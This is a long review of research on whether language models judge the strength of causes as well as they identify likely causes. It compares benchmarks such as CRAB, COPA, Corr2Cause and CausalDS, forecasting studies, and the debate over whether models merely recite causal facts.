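GPT-5.2's predictions were right in 64% of seven-variable labs, and its graphs had nearly five missing, extra or reversed arrows on average. Yang and colleagues found that models left about half of their experiments unused, so running out of experiments was not the main problem. Some models settled on graphs that contradicted their own measurements. Asking for one check of the hypothesis against the data raised accuracy in four-variable labs from 48% to 60%, although a gain of that size could be due to chance.

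Some models picked plausible direct causes of the frequency but got the coefficients in the equation wrong. Coefficients are a standard measure of causal strength, and here the right values are known exactly, so these errors can't come from disagreement among human raters, as errors on CRAB can.

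## Do models misjudge causal strength on other tests too?

Models also misjudge causal strength on several tests other than CRAB, but not on all. They are poor at estimating the size of an effect from memory when given little more than the variables' names, and irrelevant details sway their ratings. They do better when a sentence's wording shows how firm a link is, when they can analyse data with code, and when they have a detailed plan of an experiment. The good results for data and experiments come from models released in 2026. Most of the bad results come from older models or from a model with its reasoning switched off, so part of the difference may be due to improvements in the models.

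### Effects with known sizes

CRAB's official answers are averages of ratings on which people disagreed. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using seven published causal graphs whose coefficients earlier studies had worked out. For each variable, a model receives a short description of the variable and its direct causes, with their units and possible ranges, and writes a linear equation without seeing any data. If the equation could give a value outside the variable's range, the software returns it to the model for correction.

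In one printed example, a model had to explain yearly income, in units of $10,000, by age and home ownership. It gave the equation income = −10 + 1.5 × age + 8 × owner. The signs for age and ownership are sensible, but the equation adds $15,000 for every year of age and gives a 40-year-old renter an income of $500,000. This passed the range check, which allowed incomes of up to $5 million.

The simplest error measure is the distance between the model's coefficients and the true ones, but it depends heavily on the units. Yamaoka and colleagues therefore rely on two others. The first looks at variables with at least two causes. It rescales each variable's coefficients so that their squares add up to 1, does the same with the true coefficients, and measures how far apart they are:

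distance = √ [ sum of (rescaled model coefficient − rescaled true coefficient)² ]

If the true coefficients are 3 and 4, they become 0.6 and 0.8. A model that answers 4 and 3 gets a distance of 0.28, while one that answers 30 and 40 gets a distance of zero, although it overstates both effects tenfold. The distance therefore measures errors in the relative sizes of the effects on one variable, but not in their absolute sizes.

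The second measure counts the variables for which the model lists all the coefficients in the right order, from lowest to highest. A model can sometimes get the order right from the signs alone. If the true coefficients are −2 and 3, for example, it only needs to know which cause lowers the variable and which raises it.

A model that always answered zero would have a distance of √K, where K is the number of variables with at least two causes (counting a rescaled zero as zero). Yamaoka and colleagues do not report K, but the ordering count cannot exceed K, so the best counts give a minimum for it.

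| Graph | K, at least | Distance for all zeros, at least | Gemini 2.5 Flash, distance | GPT-5.4, distance | Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct orders | GPT-5.4, correct orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle wasting | 2 | 1.41 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Credit card spending | 8 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 7.52 | 6.36 |
| Food security | 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Algae in a lake | 2 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
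| Word learning | 3 | 1.73 | 2.04 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 2.24 |
| Soil in earthquakes | 3 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 2.80 | 2.96 |
| Stock prices | 4 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 or 1.18 | 3.48 | 3.68 or 3.80 |

Both models beat the all-zero answer on six of the seven graphs, so their answers carry some information about which causes matter more. (The study gives two sets of figures for GPT-5.4 on stock prices.) GPT-5.4 might have done better with reasoning on, but Yamaoka and colleagues turned it off so they could set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero.

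The distance leaves out variables with only one cause, because rescaling reduces their coefficient to its sign. A model can still get that sign wrong. On the food security graph, the distance for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rises from 0.40 to 2.04 when these variables are included, which is exactly what one reversed sign would add. The distance barely varied between runs, so the model must have made this mistake in nearly all of them.

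Even at temperature zero, the larger models' answers changed from run to run. Gemini's average distance on the credit card graph was 1.00, with a margin of error of 0.23 over 25 runs, so a typical run differed from the average by more than 0.5. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was consistent but usually less accurate.

Yamaoka and colleagues then changed the units of the muscle-wasting graph from micromolar to nanomolar. The graph's variables are concentrations, so the change cancels out and the coefficients should stay the same. But GPT-5.4's raw error fell from 17.0 to 8.1, so its estimates depended on the units used in the question. The researchers suggest that larger numbers may give a model more digits to work with.

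Yamaoka and colleagues also tested four versions of the credit card graph, each with one false arrow added. The right coefficient for a false arrow is zero. Gemini's distance rose in every version, to between 1.24 and 1.99, and Gemini put fewer variables in order. They conclude that false arrows generally make performance worse, but GPT-5.4's distance fell in all four versions, from 1.96 to as low as 0.90.

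That improvement is probably noise. Each prompt mentions only one variable and its direct causes, so adding a false arrow changes only one prompt. Yet GPT-5.4's squared error fell by more than two-thirds with each of three false arrows, which pointed to three different variables. At most one variable could have accounted for that much of the error, so GPT-5.4 must have answered the unchanged prompts differently from one batch of runs to the next.

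### The same link in different surroundings

Researchers can test strength judgments without knowing the right answer by changing something that should make no difference. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, asked 323 people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. Some people read only about that link. Others read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to the defaults, or a fork, in which the defaults also have a second effect. The rating should be the same in all three cases, because once defaults have risen, it does not matter what raised them or what else they cause.

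People rated the link 7.5 points higher in the chain than alone and 8.7 points higher than in the fork. They rated it about equally in the fork and alone. The evidence for the chain effect is weak. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.014 and 0.010), but a Bayesian comparison of the same data slightly favoured no difference.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous rated the link 67.6 on average in the chain, 64.9 in the fork and 55.1 alone. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that models, like people, rate the link higher in chains, and that they probably learned to do so from language. But the models also rated the link about 10 points higher in the fork than alone, and people did not. The models may simply rate a link as stronger when the text includes more information about it.

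The models' answers also depended on temperature, which controls how random those answers are. At temperature zero, GPT-4 rated the chain and the fork the same, and it preferred the chain only at higher temperatures. All three models' answers were most like people's at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9.

### How strong is "causes"?

When someone says that one thing causes another, a listener has to guess how reliably it does so. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared the guesses of four models with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. In one scenario, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, but the text gives no probabilities. People and models rated how likely one of the three was, given facts about the others, in eleven combinations.

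The researchers then looked for the causal strengths that best explained each set of answers. On average, the students' answers fit an effect that occurs 23% of the time with neither cause and 71% of the time with one, a difference of 48 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the figures are 12% and 79%, a difference of 67 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus also treated the causes as stronger than people did, while GPT-3.5 treated them as weaker.

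Three of the same researchers repeated the comparison with more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*. They used Cheng's assumption that causes act independently:

chance of the effect = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ

Here n is the number of causes present, m is the strength of each (its causal power), and b is the chance that the effect occurs without any of them. The gap between m and b was larger for most models than for people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was close to the maximum of 1, which means the model treated "causes" as meaning that the effect always follows and that almost nothing else produces it. A model that interprets news reports the same way would overrate the strength of causes, though nobody has tested this.

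The models' reading is not necessarily wrong, since the prompts did not say whether other causes existed. But it affects what they infer about rival causes. After a forest fire, learning that lightning struck should make arson less likely, which psychologists call explaining away. The researchers measured it as the drop in the probability of one cause, given the effect, when the other cause is present instead of absent. If each cause is present half the time, the drop is 0.5 when m is 1 and b is 0, but only 0.06 when both are 0.5. The drop was about 0.1 for people and much larger for most models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* counts weak explaining away as a human bias, but people should explain away weakly if they assume that there are many unmentioned causes.

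Models have less to guess when the wording shows how firm a causal link is. In *Automated classification of causal relations. Evaluating different LLM performances*, Magnifico (2025) had nine models label 272 scientific sentences as stating a strong link, a weak link or a contrast between links. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached F1 scores of about 0.85 in the best of three runs. Always choosing one of the most common labels would score about 0.4. "Strong" here means that the sentence explicitly states cause and effect, not that the effect is large, so the test measures reading more than causal judgment.

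### Data to analyse

The simplest data problem is one where the effect is zero. Simari and Martinez (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence gave no reason to think a possible cause worked, and asked models how effective it was. Every model they tested inferred causal links that the evidence did not support, a mistake people also make.

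Real data sets are harder because the analyst has to choose the right comparison. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 simulated data sets with more than 500 rows each. In one, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects who takes the drug and who recovers. Ten models answered either directly from the raw data or after writing code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of points that a good analysis should cover. GPT-4o's grades differed from those of three statistics students by 11% of the available points on average.

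These are percentages of the available points, first for direct answers and then with code:

| Model | All questions | Confounding | Experiments and effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 → 43.0 | 41.4 → 62.0 | 45.2 → 51.9 |
| DeepSeek chat | 32.4 → 36.1 | 25.9 → 38.6 | 52.4 → 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 → 37.3 | 17.3 → 47.1 | 33.6 → 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 → 29.4 | 18.7 → 32.9 | 47.6 → 47.3 |
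| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 → 31.8 | 20.1 → 37.2 | 37.6 → 43.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 → 7.7 | 17.3 → 4.7 | 29.8 → 13.2 |

Writing code helped all the stronger models with confounding but helped less with effect sizes. It hurt Mistral 7B, whose programs often failed to run. o4-mini scored lower with code on three of the six kinds of task, including questions about mediators, although Du and colleagues describe substantial gains on every kind.

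Hints affected scores more than code did. Each question came in five versions. The easiest named the confounder and included an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest asked only whether one thing affected another. With code, o4-mini scored 56.7% on the easiest version and 32.8% on the hardest. Part of that drop may be due to grading, because a correct answer to the vaguest version can still leave out points on the grader's list.

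Another experiment tested whether names could override the data. The researchers named a drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and supplied data in which it was either good or bad for health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the name every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases.

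Newer models handle data much better. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on artificial data sets with a story attached, such as farmers whose subsidies affect irrigation and soil erosion. Models can run code, and they should decline some questions because the data can't support an answer. On a 100-question exam taken three times, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the questions with right-or-wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 81%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69%, a score that includes some refusals by its safety filters.

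On questions with numerical answers, the median error was 0.08 for GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3, 0.10 for Fable 5.1 and 0.22 for GPT-5.5. Leban and colleagues divide each error by 1 plus a typical size for that kind of question, so a score of 0.08 means an error of about 8% of the typical size when that size is large, and more than 8% when it is small. The numerical questions include ordinary predictions as well as causal effects, so the scores do not measure judgments of causal strength alone. Models also did worse on questions that required a range that should contain the answer.

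### Everyday activities and the backdoor criterion

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024), in *COLD*, tried to measure causal strength in the kind of everyday event that COPA covers. They define it as how much making one event happen, rather than preventing it, raises the probability of another:

strength = P(E2 | do(E1)) − P(E2 | do(not E1))

Checking in a bag should have a large effect on whether an air traveller waits at the luggage belt and no effect on whether they find the boarding gate.

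To estimate this without an experiment, they use the backdoor criterion, a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. For example, if travellers who arrive early are more likely both to check in a bag and to buy coffee, bags and coffee will go together even if neither affects the other. The association runs through a "back door", a path that starts with an arrow into the supposed cause: bag ← early arrival → coffee.

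A set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every such path and contains no effects of the cause, because holding an effect fixed can hide what the cause does, as with smoking and tar. With a suitable set z, the adjustment is the same weighted average that corrects for mild and severe cases in the treatment example:

P(E2 | do(E1)) = sum over z of P(E2 | E1, z) × P(z)

In COLD, z is everything that happened earlier in the activity. Joshi and colleagues took written step-by-step descriptions of activities such as baking a cake. They showed a model the steps leading up to E1, stated that E1 did or did not happen, and used the probabilities the model gave its possible answers to estimate the effect on E2. They averaged the results over many descriptions and chose the option with the greater strength. A simpler version used only the model's sense of which event comes first. These are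 average accuracies over five activities, in per cent, where guessing scores 50:

| Model | Asked to choose | Strength from order alone | Strength with backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.9 | 44.1 | 66.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.5 | 58.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 57.4 | 66.0 |
| phi-2 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 57.6 |

Adjustment helped three of these four models, but all four did better when they simply chose an option. Five graduate students scored 92.2% on a sample of 100 questions. The study's most impressive gain, for Gemma 7B, is doubtful. Gemma's unadjusted scores are identical to RoBERTa's on all five activities, which looks like a copying error.

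The method also assumes that the descriptions mention every common cause and are all equally typical. When the researchers estimated strength by counting events in the descriptions, without a language model, they scored between 25% and 47%, worse than guessing. This may be because people tend to leave out obvious steps when they describe a routine. COLD uses strength only to rank two options, so its results do not show whether the estimated strengths are accurate.

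### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence on current models comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), so an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average outcome by a tenth of its usual spread.

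The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The second column removes the part of the error that comes from chance in the trials themselves, and covers only the 538 effects for which that was possible.

| Forecast | Typical error (SD) | Without chance error in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.20 | 0.20 |
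| Average effect in the other papers | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Astra's forecasts are clearly better than both simple rules, but they are still rough. Its typical error is about three-quarters of the typical effect size, which is also the error of the all-zero forecast. A few large misses raise Astra's figure, since half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

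Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. This fits the contrast with Yamaoka and colleagues' test, which gave models only short descriptions of the variables. The models in Vivalt's test also reasoned at high effort. Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same results, so we don't know how the models compare with economists.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in Ghana and Sweden. The models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the campaign effects they implied varied erratically in sign and size. Models trained on numerical data could match the observed rates without learning how the campaigns changed them.

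A simulated trial is an unreliable way to measure causal strength because the effect is a small difference between two large numbers. If a campaign raises vaccination by 3 points and a model's estimates of the rate in each group are independently off by about 5 points, its estimate of the effect will be off by about 7 points and will often have the wrong sign. Forecasting the effect directly, as Vivalt's models did, avoids the subtraction.

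## What does the gap show about whether models understand causes?

The gap shows that a model can pick out likely causes without judging how strong they are as people do. It doesn't show whether the model understands causes, because a perfect COPA score can come from memorized answers and a poor CRAB score can have several explanations. The main arguments about causal understanding date from 2023 and 2024, and newer results have weakened some of them.

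### The causal parrot argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case against models understanding causes in *Causal Parrots*. They start from a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations alone almost never show what an intervention would do. Language models learn from text and run no experiments, so by this argument they should fail on causal questions however large they grow, but they often answer correctly.

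*Causal Parrots* proposes that models can pick out likely causes because text contains causal conclusions that people have already reached. Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the data, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. A model only has to learn to associate the encyclopedia's statement with the question. Zečević and colleagues call this a correlation of causal facts.

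Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich, and each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Poor countries do not eat a lot of chocolate or have many laureates. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 50% have many laureates, but if every country were made to eat more, the share with many laureates would stay at 25%. A model couldn't learn this from data on chocolate and laureates alone, but it could from a text stating that wealth causes both.

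Zečević and colleagues conjecture that all of a model's correct causal answers come from reciting causal facts in its training data. If so, models should do well on relationships that people often write about, repeat the mistakes in their sources, and fail when they have to work out something new. Proving the conjecture would require tracing the causal facts in the training data and showing that reciting them minimises the training error. The researchers consider both steps practically infeasible, so they tested only whether models' answers look like recited facts.

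Zečević and colleagues asked models 20 logic questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 scored 45%, although always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right. It also got all 15 similar questions with invented words such as "Quab" right, once the prompt contained worked examples. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 had trained on an earlier version of their paper, but they could not check. When asked only to recall well-known causal graphs, GPT-4 had F1 scores between 0.51 and 0.64. The researchers call the models underwhelming parrots, but poor recall is hardly evidence that a model works by reciting facts.

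In their survey *Causality for Large Language Models*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) restated the view that models are good at explaining known causes but poor at causal reasoning. They argue that models trained to predict words cannot hold some variables constant while changing others.

Recent Corr2Cause results contradict the strong version of the parrot view. A program generates the systems in the questions, so models cannot have read whether A causes C in them, yet the best models of 2026 usually judge such claims correctly. Defenders of the view could reply that the models have read about the PC algorithm and are reciting its rules. But applying those rules to new problems is reasoning by any ordinary standard, just as it is when a student applies a method learned from a textbook.

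CRAB doesn't support the parrot view much either, although the survey *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) cites it as an example of similar behaviour. If GPT-4 had been reciting, it should have done much better on events from before its training data ended, but it did clearly better on them only when choosing among four causes.

### What names alone can tell a model

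Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They considered knowing what causes what to be a real and useful ability that purely statistical methods lack.

The best-known evidence offered for causal understanding in models is GPT-4's score of 96% on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, well ahead of the statistical methods. The 108 pairs are of quantities such as altitude and temperature, and GPT-4 saw only their names. The statistical methods worked from measurements, which is hard with only two variables because the usual independence tests need a third.

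The score has two weaknesses. Kıcıman and colleagues themselves found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much or all of the collection. The collection's creators also do not guarantee that its official answers are correct. Zečević and colleagues point to one pair, the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, for which it is unclear what a correct answer would show.

Memorisation makes the 96% unreliable but doesn't mean the models lack causal knowledge. *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (2023) reports a different test in which GPT-4 gave the right causal direction in 103 of 110 cases.

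The two camps disagree less than they seem to. According to Zečević and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues accept that correlations between causal facts in the training text could reasonably explain their results. The two groups disagree mainly about whether such knowledge counts as understanding. Zečević and colleagues distinguish knowing from understanding, but they also compare models to people, who usually just remember that mountains are cold.

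The high COPA scores are what we would expect if models rely on stored knowledge about causes. This also helps explain why models can be poor at judging causal strength, because writers say that one thing causes another far more often than they say by how much. The model that added $15,000 of income for every year of age was right that income rises with age, but its figure was absurdly large.

### Three kinds of causal question

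In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) sorted causal questions by what it takes to answer them and predicted which ones models could handle.

| Type of question | Example | Expectation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling known relationships | Will my minor spine injury make my shoulder numb? | Models will solve these |
| Finding new relationships in data | Given these climate measurements of A and B, which causes the other? | Beyond current models |
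| Estimating the size of an effect | What dose of steroid should this patient get this time? | Beyond current models |

Their evidence was a handful of conversations with GPT-4 in March 2023. They argued that generating text one token at a time was not enough for the last two types, which need precise calculation and carefully chosen assumptions. They suggested letting models call causal software, much as a model can use Python for multiplication instead of learning to do it itself.

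Their expectations were reasonable at the time. On Corr2Cause that year, GPT-4 did hardly better than always answering yes. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered nearly all the right-or-wrong questions in CausalDS, where models can run code on data. The improvement partly vindicates Zhang and colleagues' proposal, since a model that writes its own analysis is using a tool. Models' estimates are still rough when they have no data, as Vivalt's forecasting study shows.

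CRAB fits none of the three types. General knowledge isn't enough to determine what happened in a particular news story, and the articles contain no data set to analyse. The model does have to estimate the size of an effect, but no formula turns two news reports into a grade. Progress on data problems is therefore weak evidence of progress on CRAB.

### Tests that memory can pass

*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) examined 39 data sets and concluded that models can answer many of them, including COPA, e-CARE and the Tübingen pairs, by retrieving what they already know. Models can also take a shortcut on multiple-choice questions by picking the option most similar to the question.

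They also found poor questions. One e-CARE item asks for the effect of a man analysing the composition of the soil, and the options are that he discovered many different elements or that "He did it."

Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a better benchmark, but they don't consider all four necessary. The table applies them to three of the tests used to show the gap. Its entries for COPA and CRAB are mostly judgments based on how those tests work.

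| Criterion | COPA | Corr2Cause | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs causal, not just correlational, reasoning | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Open-ended | No, two options | No, yes or no | Only in the 0-to-100 version |
| Can grow more complex | No | Yes, by adding variables | Partly, since some events have more candidate causes |
| Impossible to answer from memory | No | Yes | Not entirely, since the news is real |

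None of the three meets every criterion. Corr2Cause comes closest, but Yang and colleagues doubt that it resembles real causal judgment, because most people who didn't know the algorithm would fail it too.

They acknowledge that people use memory too, but argue that a person could answer a similar question about a fictional world, so a fair test should include such worlds. This is a good reason not to treat a high COPA score as proof of reasoning, but it doesn't justify treating a low score elsewhere as proof that a model can't reason.

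### Competence and performance

Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to the study of language in 1965. An exam result can misrepresent a student's competence, because a student might pass by cheating or fail by panicking.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which gives these examples, argues that researchers apply the distinction almost only to language models' good scores. They look for tricks behind those scores but take bad scores at face value.

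Causal test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Leading models' scores on CLadder barely fell when Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and background conditions, so a good score there doesn't establish that a model uses the graph. GPT-4o made many mistakes on stories that contradicted its stored knowledge, but very few when it first put the events in causal order, so its answers to direct questions often understated what it could do.

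The distinction can be used to excuse any failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs this sort of evidence. If a model's CRAB scores jumped when it was given the workers' definitions, that would count as such evidence.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. On this view, asking a model to grade causal strength from 0 to 100 may miss knowledge that its probabilities contain. But when Joshi and colleagues calculated causal strength from models' probabilities, the results were worse than the models' direct choices.

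Researchers can also judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". The 98.7% that graduate students scored on CRAB may be an example. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a second panel of seven workers, one typical worker would match only about 39% of CRAB's official answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 both did better than that. If their scores showed that a model doesn't understand causes, then most of the people who graded CRAB wouldn't understand causes either.

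Lange and Kording argue in *Causality in the human niche* (2025) that people reason about causes using a large store of knowledge and simple, "good-enough" causal models. When a vase breaks, for example, people say that the cat knocked it off the shelf and ignore the physics of cracks. On this account, using stored knowledge is a normal part of human causal thinking. But people also learn by acting on the world and watching what happens, which a model that only reads about events can't do.

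### Would a single causal ability produce these scores?

If all the tests measured one general ability, a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. In the study by Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on COPA, 92% on CLadder, 51% on CRAB and 38% on Corr2Cause. After correction for guessing, the scores are 1.00, 0.84, 0.35 and 0.07.

A single ability could still explain a drop like this, because some tests may be harder than others. The order of the models is more informative, because if the tests differed only in difficulty, the same models would rank highest on each. The table ranks the study's three reasoning models and, with step-by-step prompts, three of its strongest ordinary models.

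| Model | Rank on CLadder | Rank on CRAB |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 3 |
| o1 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two tests is −0.54, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. Six models are too few to show that the two skills conflict, and most of the scores come from only 100 questions. But o3-mini and Claude 3.5 each lead the other by at least 20 points on one of the tests, a reversal too large to be chance.

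The scores therefore don't measure only a single causal ability. Doing well on CLadder takes calculation, while doing well on CRAB takes reading the news and setting the boundaries between grades where the workers did. Models could still have a general causal ability but score poorly because they lack these other skills, just as someone who understands physics may fail an exam in a language they read badly.

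A model that can recall likely causes can't necessarily judge how strong the causal links are. GPT-4o had a perfect COPA score but graded CRAB's pairs about as well as a random guesser, so a model's skill at choosing causes is not a good reason to trust its causal grades. A low CRAB score also shows that a model, used with that prompt, is a poor substitute for a panel of human readers.

A low score on CRAB does not show that a model lacks causal understanding, because the labels are noisy and the models and the workers read different definitions. It also does not show that the model will misjudge causal strength elsewhere, because a reader's impression of a news story is a different quantity from the measured effect of a treatment.

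### The debate since 2025

Recent evidence still supports the sceptics. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' difficulties in fields such as healthcare to limited causal reasoning ability. *CausalityCheck* reports that 18 models misidentified causal chains in complex tasks and relied on "empirical inference".

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether models have memorised well-known causal networks by asking them to reproduce the networks from prompts that reveal little or none of them. When the prompt revealed none of a small network about cancer, the F1 score was a perfect 1.00 in all four sets of results. The paper concludes that claims of models outperforming statistical methods are misleading, and recommends building tests from scientific findings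 published after a model's training. The results are strong evidence against using famous networks as tests, but they don't show how models would do on new ones.

On the other side, *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer causal direction that can't rely on recalled facts. The method takes two sequences of events, such as alarms from two parts of a computer network, replaces the event names with random symbols, and measures how surprising the sequences are to a language model in each order. Suppose sequence X has a surprise of 40 by itself and Y adds 25 after it, for a total of 65. If Y comes first, it has a surprise of 38 and X adds 31, for a total of 69. The total is lower with X first, which suggests that X caused Y.

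The method beat standard algorithms on several data sets. But the researchers designed the rule, and the model only supplied the probabilities. The result therefore shows that models capture patterns useful for causal inference, but not that they would draw the inference themselves. The method also assumes that one sequence caused the other, so, like COPA, it only involves choosing between two options.

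*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives a philosophical account of how a model could learn causal structure from text. It argues that models probably use variational induction, which means working out what matters by comparing cases that differ in some respects. A model sees many sentences with different words in different contexts and learns which differences change what comes next. If the training texts are well chosen, the structure it learns will reflect relationships in the world. The choice of texts matters because a change in wording can alter the next sentence without corresponding to a cause.

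*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested the broader claim that models only reuse patterns from their training data. Models received written descriptions of invented languages with rare or unknown combinations of features, and they often followed the rules even when common patterns would have led to a different answer. This undermines that claim, but none of the tasks involved causal reasoning.

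More test scores may not end the dispute, because people disagree about what understanding is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes accounts in which understanding requires suitable internal models of the world, so correct answers alone would not be enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand language.

### Proposing causes and weighing them

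In practice, whether a model understands causes matters less than which part of a causal problem it handles. Models are already useful for suggesting causes. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo drew causal graphs from the variables' names alone. Questionnaire participants rated these graphs slightly more accurate than experts' graphs and far more accurate than those from statistical algorithms. Combining the algorithms with GPT-4 also brought the algorithms' graphs closer to the experts'. Both results measure agreement with what people already believe, so they don't show that a model would propose a cause that experts had missed.

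Estimates of causal strength should rest on evidence from outside the language model where possible. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) describe a system that works this way. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, receives a known causal graph and proposes four experiments at each step. The system runs the most informative one in a simulation, and a separate program estimates the strength of each link from the results. In networks with 30 variables, the system's total error was 1.95, compared with about 5.8 when the experiments were chosen at random.

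Cooper and Velasquez also trained the language model on which proposal was better, not on how much better. The value of an experiment fell about 500-fold as the system learned, but the ranking of the candidates stayed fairly stable, so the ranking was easier to learn from, as it is in the contrast between COPA and CRAB.

No one can run such experiments on the events in a news story. Someone investigating a blackout could ask a model to list possible causes, including ones that the reports mention only in passing, and then check each against the records. If the investigator also wants the model to rate the strength of each cause, the prompt should define the scale and what each cause is being compared with. Comparing the model's ratings with several people's independent ratings of a sample of cases would show how far to trust the model's.
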